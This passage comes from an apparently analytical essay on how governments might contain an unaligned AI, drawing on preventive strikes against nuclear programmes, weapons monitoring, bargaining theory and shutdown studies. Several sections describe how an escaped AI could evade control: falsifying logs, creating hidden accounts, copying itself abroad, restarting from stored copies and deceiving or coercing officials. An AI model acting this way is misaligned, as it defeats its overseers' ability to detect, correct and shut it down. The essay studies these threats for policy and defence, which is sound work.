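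The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for longer and was much larger. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned such weapons, then expanded its work behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, until the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Other governments grasped the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. The convention had no inspectors, so this was a failure of intelligence rather than inspection, but it shows how well weapons work can be hidden among legitimate laboratories.

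Monitoring has also had successes. In 1992 the agency analysed samples from North Korea and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. Monitoring may have deterred other governments from starting programmes, and such cases leave no trace. A large AI data centre would be harder to hide than a biological laboratory, because it needs a lot of power and chips that very few factories can make.

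Even so, the record gives little support for a miss rate of one in 100,000. If there have been about thirty serious secret weapons programmes since 1945, even a perfect record would only put the miss rate below about 10%, by the rule for staged attacks, and the record is far from perfect. The Syrian and Soviet cases also depended on information from inside. MIRI's draft relies on whistleblowers too, and they may be a good safeguard against a government or company that employs hundreds of people, but an unaligned AI working mostly through copies of itself might have no insider willing to report it.

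The best-documented test of mass surveillance is the American programme that collected the numbers, times and durations of nearly all domestic telephone calls, but not their content, after the attacks of September 2001. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, reviewed the programme in 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. Useful leads still came mainly from ordinary investigations of particular suspects. Call records contain far less than the video from a freedom tag, so the finding does not prove that richer surveillance would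 fail.

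## Why would containment turn to force, and what could force reach?

An enforcer that cannot rely on its monitoring has a reason to strike early. It could instead let a suspect AI, or the company or state that owns it, keep its computers in exchange for a promise never to build a weapon. Political scientists have explained why such deals can fail even when both sides are rational, know each other's strength and would lose something by fighting.

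### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely offer to respect its neighbour's share, but no court or police force can hold it to that offer once it is stronger. The neighbour foresees this and may prefer to fight while it can still win. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, lies behind other causes of war that Fearon had treated separately, such as the advantage of striking first.

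A simplified version of their models shows how large the shift has to be. Two states divide a prize that yields one unit of value a year forever. Each values next year's unit at δ times this year's, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − δ). If the declining state attacks now, it wins the stream with probability *p*. If it waits a year, its chance of winning falls to *p* − Δ and stays there. War reduces each side's payoff by *c*.

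Attacking now is worth *p*/(1 − δ) − *c* to the declining state. If it waits, the most its rival can offer this year is the whole unit. From next year on, the rival will accept nothing worse than what it could get by fighting, which leaves the declining state at most (*p* − Δ)/(1 − δ) + *c*. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δ[(*p* − Δ)/(1 − δ) + *c*]. The declining state does better by attacking when

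Δ > [(1 − δ)/δ] × [1 − *p* + (1 + δ)*c*].

Suppose δ is 0.9, so that the stream is worth ten units, and each side loses one unit by fighting. A state with a 70% chance of winning gets 7 − 1 = 6 by attacking. If its chance is about to fall to 60%, waiting could bring it as much as 7.3, so a peaceful deal is possible. If its chance is about to fall to 30%, waiting brings at most 4.6, so it attacks. The state attacks if its chance is about to fall by more than roughly 24 percentage points.

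Even then the war is wasteful, because a permanent split of 65 to 35 would give the declining state 6.5 and the rising state 3.5, whereas war gives them 6 and 2. But a year later the rising state could get 6 by fighting, so it would have no reason to accept 3.5, and both sides know this in advance. The deal could survive if an outsider enforced it, if the shift in power came slowly, or if the rising state gave up whatever was about to make it strong.

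Patience makes preventive war more attractive if the damage from war is temporary. With δ at 0.99 and the same one-unit loss from war, a fall of just over two percentage points is enough to make attack worthwhile. The proportional-share ideal concerns the very long run, so people who take it seriously are patient in this sense. The prospect of lasting damage restrains them. If war destroyed a tenth of each side's whole future stream, the break-even fall would go back up to about 20 percentage points.

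### When the rising party owns almost nothing

The rising state in this model can eventually conquer its neighbour. A minor holder that acquires a pathogen gains only the ability to do more damage. It still has no army or territory, and the majority would still win any ordinary contest for resources. The minor holder still faces a commitment problem, because it cannot bind itself never to use the weapon or make demands with it, but the majority now fears losing the prize altogether.

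This calls for a different comparison. Let *R* be the chance that a minor holder, if left alone, eventually destroys everything the majority has, and *x* the fraction of the majority's wealth that it extracts by threats. A strike costs a fraction *k* of that wealth and disarms the minor holder with probability *s*. If the strike fails, the chance of destruction becomes *R*′, which may be much higher than *R*, since the survivor now has a reason to use its weapon at once. As a rough sum, the majority does better by striking when

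*k* + (1 − *s*)*R*′ < *R* + *x*.

Suppose toleration carries a 10% chance of destruction and a further 5% loss from concessions. Suppose also that a strike brings a 1% loss whether or not it works, and that a failed strike raises the chance of destruction to 50%. The expected loss is then 15% for toleration, 6% for a strike with a 90% chance of success, and 26% for a strike with a 50% chance. On these assumptions, the majority should strike only if its chance of success is at least 72%.

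A minor holder is a more tempting target than a great power because it is weaker. Raiding a server room may take a warrant and a few police officers rather than the army needed to invade a country, so *k* is small. The decision to use force then depends on *s*, which depends on whether the enforcer can find everything it needs to destroy. The minor holder can make the same calculation, which gives it a reason to hide and to arm itself quickly. It could offer to let inspectors in, but a single copy of an AI cannot promise anything on behalf of copies that the inspectors don't know about.

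North Korea is the closest existing case of a minor holder that obtained such a weapon. Fearon discusses it in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The country has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous to attempt. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it has not been able to make the Kim regime give up its programme. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, where size and strength decide the winner, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of destruction.

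It is mildly reassuring that North Korea's weapons have protected it without winning it a large share of the world's wealth. But its rulers want to stay alive, and the location of their capital is known. An AI that placed no value on its own survival could outbid anyone in Fearon's auction. An AI without a known location would also be hard to deter, because nobody would know where to retaliate.

### Would states go to war over AI?

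Most research on preventive attack and AI concerns rival states. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, assumed that rapid progress towards AGI continues and asked how this would affect international stability. They built a framework of the variables that push states towards preventive war and worked through three scenarios. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Their revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

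Under the inequality for rival states, the two cases might differ because a state that already has AGI may expect its new strength to make an attack likely to succeed with few losses, while a state trying to break a monopoly has to attack someone stronger. If so, the state that is ahead has the most temptation to attack, and it is also best placed to become the world's enforcer.

Leaders' expectations of AI matter as much as its capabilities. Drawing on the RAND work, the newsletter issue *Import AI 430* says that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could itself raise the risk of war, but that keeping them ignorant seems crazy. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, stresses that a state might attack because it wrongly believed its rival was about to gain the power to disarm it.

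Fearon thinks that belief would be wrong. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would need either to destroy all of its rival's weapons at once or to build a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. The rival could add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. A nuclear-armed state would stay dangerous to invade even if its rival reached AGI first, so Fearon sees no good case for attacking to stop a rival from getting AGI first.

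His essay is much less reassuring about small actors. He expects the worst effects of AGI to come from individuals and small groups gaining access to weapons of mass destruction, which would let them cause great destruction with few resources. He writes that he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security as agents in their own right. His case against preventive war therefore covers a rising China or a rising United States, but not an unaligned AI with a foothold.

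He also warns that if we imagine AGI can do anything the laws of physics permit, no precaution is ever enough, and the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere. This warning applies to any argument for force, because an enforcer who reasons about *R* this way can justify any strike.

### Switching off a system at home

Inside its own country, a government can use force against an AI without bombs, by ordering a company to shut down the system, disconnect it from the internet or cut its electricity. But in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI that had escaped its operator's control.

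They arrange the possible responses as a ladder, from the most precise to the costliest.

| Response | Who carries it out | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect the AI and cancel its passwords | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
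| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Close the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable, or is compromised |
| Force network companies to cut the connection | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup generators take over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

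Colgan and colleagues chose a moderate emergency because officials might simply ignore the legal obstacles in one that threatened civilisation. In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new accounts for itself under the firm's name and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring detects nothing because the AI supplies false logs. The model's developer cannot step in because the licence gives it no control over the adapted version or the machines running it.

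They identify five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail. Officials might not be able to locate the hardware. Even if they did, on-site generators might keep it running, as happened in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. Legal and institutional uncertainties would cause further delays. They think a court order against the operator is the realistic route and that cutting grid power is at best a weak backstop. They also criticise current policy proposals for settling who should decide to stop a system but not how to carry out that decision.

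Most of these obstacles come from gaps in law or preparation. A government could remove many of them by passing a statute with clear emergency powers, requiring data centres to have a tested way of shutting down their generators, and keeping an up-to-date list of whom to call. Police who are already outside the right building can stop the machines inside it. But these powers would be of little use if the AI could interfere with the people using them. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system might deceive or coerce the officials involved, or tamper with the computers that transmit the order. Several steps on the ladder could then fail together, just as layers of monitoring can when they share a hidden flaw.

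### Sabotage and strikes abroad

A government cannot enforce a court order against a data centre in a hostile country. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang instead propose deterrence through mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that expectation should deter it from trying. The sabotage could begin with spies and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, escalate to bombing data centres.

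AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the proposal by arguing that if one state alone had superhuman AI scientists, its rivals would have strong reason to threaten sabotage, because that state might develop weapons strong enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. No promise from the leading state could reassure its rivals, which is the commitment problem again.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reply that AI deterrence is unlike nuclear deterrence, partly because each side can see less of what the other is doing. A missile launch is sudden and unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, and much of the improvement comes from software and data that satellites can't photograph. A state that can't tell how far its rival has progressed may strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. If the rival can't tell what would provoke an attack,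 it doesn't know what to avoid.

Retaliation is a second difficulty. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole nuclear arsenal, and that dozens of warheads might survive. This weakens the motive for sabotage, because a state with a working deterrent has less to fear from its rival's AI. It also makes sabotage riskier, because a nuclear-armed victim could retaliate with its own warheads. Covert sabotage lowers that risk, but a covert attacker can't easily make the open threats that deterrence needs.

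A strike may also cause only a short delay. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90% of the stock but leaves the supply of new chips untouched. Deliveries would restore the old level in about eleven months. The country would reach ten times the old level only six or seven weeks later than it would have without the attack, because most of the chips it needed had not yet been made when the attack happened. Destroying the chip factories would cause a much longer delay. But the most advanced ones are in Taiwan and supply much of the world, so the attacker would probably lose chips it depends on too.

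Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, considers such options from the American side in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists. He examines the choices the United States and China would face in four phases: when both are pursuing AGI, when one is about to achieve it, when only one has it, and when both have it.

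TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes on the use of force. A state that has fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The last option, which he calls the most dangerous, is missiles and bombs. Stokes recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, diplomatic channels with China, and better tracking of progress towards AGI. TechRadar's headline overstates this as a call to bomb China, but he does take the option seriously. According to 华侨网, in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), he has urged American agencies to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify measures that include preventive strikes before China has AGI.

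In the same Chinese-language article, William Hartung, an American arms analyst, warns that any strike on Chinese data centres would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He thinks it would be extremely reckless to attack them over what somebody might do with them later. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, equates talk of such strikes with terrorism. Its more substantial point is that if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids can count as a strategic threat, none of them is safe. Stokes's reasoning about the state that is behind would apply to China whenever the United States is ahead, as it is now.

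Miles Brundage, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that governments first agree on safety standards and ways to check them, then attach graded penalties to violations, such as losing access to chips, remote shutdown of hardware, sanctions and, in extreme cases, military action. Force would be less arbitrary because a state would know what would bring an attack and how to avoid one. This comes closer to the outside enforcement that the commitment problem requires, but it needs an agreement that the rivals have not made. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war altogether in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience first in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

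### What Iran's drones did to Amazon

In March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. The strikes provided direct evidence of what physical attack does to a large computing service. Two of the data centres, in the United Arab Emirates, took direct hits, and a drone that landed nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes structural damage, loss of power, and further damage from the water used to put out the fires. It concludes that data centres in general are costly to conceal and often easy to disable, since an attacker can aim at the cooling, transformers or generators instead of the chips.

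Amazon divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another if one fails. This works well against a fire or a power cut but badly against an enemy who hits several zones at once. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes put two of the three zones in the Emirates out of action, and standard backup plans failed. In April a second zone in Bahrain went down and took the whole region offline.

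A few cheap drones can close a data centre for a long time. On 15 September, more than six months after the first Iranian strikes, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). It was still working on the other two Emirati zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

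But after the March strike, Amazon began advising customers in Bahrain to move their work elsewhere, and most had done so before the AWS region there failed in April, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. The attack destroyed buildings and any data stored only there, but software that had already been copied to another country survived. An unaligned AI that expected an attack could also copy itself to another country beforehand.

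These strikes are limited evidence about attacks on AI training, because they hit general-purpose cloud facilities. Training a leading AI model is harder to move elsewhere, because few other sites have enough chips. Iran was also already at war, so we can learn little from the strikes about how a nuclear power would respond to an attack in peacetime. The strikes have already changed builders' plans. Reuters reports that the Emirates are considering spreading out a major AI data-centre project and putting parts of it underground. Successful strikes may therefore make later targets harder to find or destroy.

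### Copies without an address

A rival state's data centre has a known address and owner, so an enforcer can watch it, threaten the owner and, at terrible risk, bomb it. Israel could destroy the Iraqi and Syrian reactors because each was a building in a known place. An unaligned AI spread across rented or stolen machines may offer no such target, and Colgan and colleagues accept that their analysis doesn't cover this case. They note that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. If an AI can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

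Suppose that, on average, each running copy starts another every five days and the enforcer takes ten days to find and stop a copy. The number of copies then doubles about once a week. If a coordinated raid removed 90% of them, the AI would recover in 23 days. An AI with a single copy has an even chance of dying out before it spreads widely. With ten copies, that chance is less than one in a thousand. Early detection therefore does far more to contain the AI than a large raid later.

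If the enforcer could stop each copy within four days instead of ten, the number of copies would shrink, from a thousand to about one in four and a half months. This takes constant searching by people and software with access to a great many networks, which is preventive policing. A single strike would not be enough, because the searchers have to keep stopping copies faster than the AI makes them for as long as any remain.

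AIs are easier to contain because they need hardware. An AI agent consists of a model, which does the thinking, and a much smaller program that stores its notes and connects it to other computers. The small program can run almost anywhere, but if it relies on a model that a company hosts, the company can cut it off. An AI that runs its own copy of one of the best models needs a cluster of advanced chips, which are in limited supply, so the copies could not keep doubling for long. Cloud companies could also check who was renting their chips, and the renter would need money to pay for them.

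Stored copies are harder to deal with. The model is a file that can sit on an unplugged disk, using no electricity and sending no signals. An enforcer could stop every running copy and still face the same AI a year later if a human helper or an automated program restarted it from a stored copy.

The machines holding copies of the AI would mostly belong to people who had done nothing wrong, and some would be in other countries. Unless those countries cooperated, the enforcer would have to break into their networks or attack their territory to reach the AI. Containing a small AI could then bring back the danger of war between nuclear powers, even though neither government wanted the AI to survive.

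An enforcer that couldn't tell which machines held copies of an unaligned AI might consider shutting down all of them. If the copies were using 1% of the world's advanced chips, it would have to switch off 99 other chips for each one running a copy. Hospitals, banks and the aligned AIs helping with the search would lose their computing. People might accept that for a few days to prevent a plague, but a stored copy could start again as soon as the power came back.

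## Has preventive force stopped dangerous programmes before?

No government is known to have bombed an AI project to keep it from becoming dangerous, but several have attacked nuclear programmes for that reason. Most of these attacks were by a strong state on a weaker one that might soon have been able to destroy cities, so they are the closest available evidence of what preventive force achieves.

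### Osirak, 1981

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in 1976 and had nearly finished it by 1981. Reactors produce plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Iraq said this one was for research, but Israel's government was convinced that it served a secret weapons programme. Israel wanted to strike before the reactor started up because destroying it later could have caused a meltdown, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. Israeli jets wrecked it on 7 June 1981. The strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

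The raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor was accurate and took few resources, but the evidence for it was weak. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting the reactor and French technicians worked on the site, so Iraq would have found it hard to divert much plutonium unnoticed. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to show that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the attack, and that the attack triggered a covert one.

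She also found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. France refused to provide further help, and Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which means raising the proportion of the rare isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was close to having a bomb.

Her finding does not show whether Iraq would have been closer to a bomb in 1991 if Israel had not bombed the reactor. Saddam Hussein was at war with Iran and might have ordered a weapons programme a few years later anyway, with a working reactor and trained staff. The raid stopped Iraq from using the reactor to make a bomb, but according to the Iraqi evidence, it also led Iraq to decide sooner to seek one by other means.

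The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's programme. After its defeat, Iraq had to admit inspectors with the right to go anywhere, and over the next few years they found and destroyed most of the plants that American bombers had missed.

### Syria, 2007

Israel had much better evidence in Syria, including photographs from inside the reactor building at al-Kibar. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because he believed an unannounced attack on a sovereign country "would create severe blowback", as he wrote in a memoir quoted by Fuhrmann. American analysts were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that it belonged to a weapons programme, since they had found no plant for extracting plutonium.

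After Israel bombed Syria's reactor, Syria bulldozed the remains and did not retaliate. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to respond. Few governments condemned the raid.

The raid on Syria's reactor is the clearest success on record, as there is no good evidence that Syria tried to rebuild. In 2014 Islamic State seized much of the province around the reactor site, so the raid may have prevented something worse than a Syrian bomb. But Syria had depended on North Korea to build the reactor and fell into civil war less than four years after the raid, so nobody can tell whether a stable Syrian government would have tried again, as Iraq did.

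### Iraq, 2003

The invasion of Iraq shows that an attacker can be wrong about the weapons. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them judged that it had restarted its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned in November, and on 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

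The occupiers could then search the whole country. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group, which ran the search, reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Saddam had hoped to resume work once sanctions ended, and he had stayed ambiguous about his weapons partly to deter Iran. By the end of 2011 the war had killed about 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and cost the United States roughly $800 billion.

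Iraq had no weapons to hand over when the United States demanded them, and it could not prove that it had none. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, months after the invasion of Iraq. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006, has cited the fates of Saddam and Gaddafi as reasons to keep its weapons.

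### Iran since June 2025

By 2025 Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities, and inspectors knew in detail what was in them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. The isotope needed for a bomb makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and about 90% of weapons-grade uranium. By the IAEA's measure, Iran's 60% stock would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. American intelligence agencies had said that spring that Iran was not building a bomb.

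On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the visit never took place. The United States joined on 22 June, attacking three sites. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. It killed about a thousand people in Iran, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 in Israel.

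The uranium itself probably survived. *IAEA Report* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Newsmax, says the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of it was intact. Iran had stored some of it in tunnels at Isfahan that appear to have escaped destruction. Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 60%, so a small hidden plant could do the rest.

The attacks also ended most of the inspections. The IAEA had been carrying out hundreds a year, totalling more than 1,000 person-days, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. It withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. A September agreement to restore inspections collapsed in November. That autumn, 70 members of parliament asked for a nuclear bomb as a deterrent and for a change to the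 supreme leader Ali Khamenei's religious ruling against it, according to Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons*.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a second war. President Trump said that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. Time (2026) reported that in March his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress in writing that the June 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. Under questioning, she added that Iran still intended to rebuild. Jewish Insider (2026) reported that at the same hearing the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said Iran was continuing its nuclear development. The attackers had lost sight of much of the programme, and their officials disagreed about what was left of it.

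The second war did much more harm than the first. Its opening strikes killed Khamenei. Iran attacked targets around the Gulf, including Amazon's data centres, and nine months later diplomats were still negotiating the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. The head of the IAEA told its board in June that a drone had damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates on 17 May, and that the station had to use backup diesel generators.

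In November 2026 the uranium was still unaccounted for. According to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026), inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the latest quarter. They still don't know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. They can neither show nor rule out that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon. The United States is now offering up to $20 million for information about the programme, according to Scripps News' *US offers millions for information on Iran’s nuclear program* (2026).

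The attacks have nevertheless delayed Iran's programme. In November Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper, reported that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had said in October that there was no sign Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed plants. New work may be under way elsewhere. Satellite images show Iran quickly building an underground facility between two of its nuclear sites, according to Report's *Iran said racing to build underground facility between key nuclear sites* (2026). The American institute that analysed the images could not tell what the facility was for but did not rule out a nuclear purpose. Iran's nuclear chief says the country has put sites underground because of the threat of attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

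Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) foresaw some of this in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*. They doubted that bombing would work in Iran because its programme was spread over many sites, some of them possibly secret. They also expected Iran to rebuild fairly quickly, since it had the engineers to do so. On the public evidence, it has not rebuilt quickly, though a second round of bombing and the prospect of a third may be part of the reason.

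### Two attacks that presidents rejected

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some Americans, including several generals and the mathematician John von Neumann, wanted to use them against the Soviet Union before it could build its own. President Truman refused to do so.

The military case for preventive war was weaker than the American monopoly on atomic bombs suggests. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947. In May 1949 a committee of officers studied the plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that August, several years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely. In 1950 an official policy review, NSC-68,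 again rejected a surprise attack, partly because it might fail and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant.

In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would behave more aggressively, and he seriously considered force. According to Fuhrmann, the options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs and using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese plants. American diplomats also sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, without success. Officials thought the military burden would be too great. A State Department study argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change little and that an attack would only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

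The test showed that an attack might have hit the wrong target. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and had been watching a site at Baotou that they believed was the reactor. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which they had thought was years from producing enough.

Neither the Soviet Union nor China has used a nuclear weapon in war, and within eight years of China's first test an American president was visiting Beijing. This is evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it doesn't show that waiting was safe. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since the first Soviet test, the world would have had a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. The risk was probably much higher than that during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The people who rejected preventive war may have made the right choice and also been lucky.

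### What the attacks have in common

Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps catalogued every known attack on a nuclear programme since 1941, along with the cases in which a government seriously considered an attack but held back. In a 2011 analysis, they assessed whether each of 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 had delayed the target's ability to build a bomb.

Peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes caused only modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective because the bombers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The attacks that caused delays came well before the target country was close to having a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

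The peacetime result rests on only two strikes, at Osirak and al-Kibar, by Fuhrmann and Kreps' count up to 2012. Even if both had been complete successes, two out of two would be statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%. There were more wartime attacks, but they targeted only a handful of programmes. The Allies attacked a single heavy-water plant in occupied Norway several times, and Iraq repeatedly bombed the unfinished power station at Bushehr.

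Studying more cases would not remove the selection problem, because governments do not choose their targets at random. Fuhrmann and Kreps found in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation did little to deter attackers. States were more likely to attack a programme if they believed the government running it might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Such governments may also be the most determined to get a bomb.

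Comparing nuclear programmes that were attacked with those that weren't can mislead if governments mostly attack the determined ones. Suppose there are 40 programmes, 20 determined and 20 half-hearted. Without an attack, 60% of the determined programmes and 10% of the half-hearted ones will produce a bomb. Being attacked cuts a programme's chance of producing one by a third. If governments attack 16 of the determined programmes and 4 of the half-hearted ones, about 33% of the attacked programmes will produce a bomb, compared with 20% of the others. The comparison would suggest that attacks made proliferation worse, even though every attack made it less likely.

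Selection bias can also make attacks look better than they are. Israel went ahead with the raid on al-Kibar, which was an easy target. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. That attack would quite possibly have led to war. If governments tend to cancel the attacks most likely to go wrong, the completed ones will have a better record than an enforcer could expect from attacking every programme that worried it.

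Braut-Hegghammer avoids part of this difficulty by tracing how one government's decisions changed after an attack instead of comparing several governments. But she could do so only because the regime later fell and its scientists could talk. Historians can't yet do the same for Iran.

### How an AI foothold compares

Iraq and Syria were easy targets because each country's programme depended on one main site. Fuhrmann contrasts them with Iran, where an attacker would probably need to destroy at least half a dozen sites. An unaligned AI that has just broken into its first cluster of chips is in one place, like Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, so whoever finds it then may be able to end the danger within hours. Once it has copied itself elsewhere, it is harder to stop than Iran's programme, because it can spread faster than Iran could build plants, each of which took years.

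The two cases are partly similar because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce. But Iran's missing uranium is more like a stored copy of an AI model. Bombs destroyed the machines that enriched the uranium but apparently left the uranium itself. Inspectors would know when they had found all of it because the quantity is fixed, but nobody searching for copies of a file could be sure of having found them all.

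Dependence on suppliers helps enforcers more against AIs than against nuclear programmes. France's refusal to rebuild Osirak did lasting damage to Iraq's plans, but an AI running on rented machines depends on its suppliers every day. It would also usually have no government to protect it or retaliate on its behalf. Police in a cooperative country could seize the machines and examine them immediately, with the kind of access that UN inspectors got in Iraq only after a war.

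Israel bombed the Syrian reactor about half a year after discovering it, which gave the Israeli and American governments time to study the photographs and argue about them. An enforcer facing an AI that can spread within days would have to act sooner and on weaker evidence. That raises the chance of repeating the mistake of 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq on the basis of false intelligence about its weapons.

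A backlash like the one that followed Osirak would probably come from people, because an unaligned AI that already wants more power does not need an attack to make it determined. A small country that lost a lawful data centre to a mistaken strike might build the next one under a mountain and refuse inspections, as Iran has done, which would leave the enforcer with one more site it could not monitor.

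## Can defence and hardening make such policing unnecessary?

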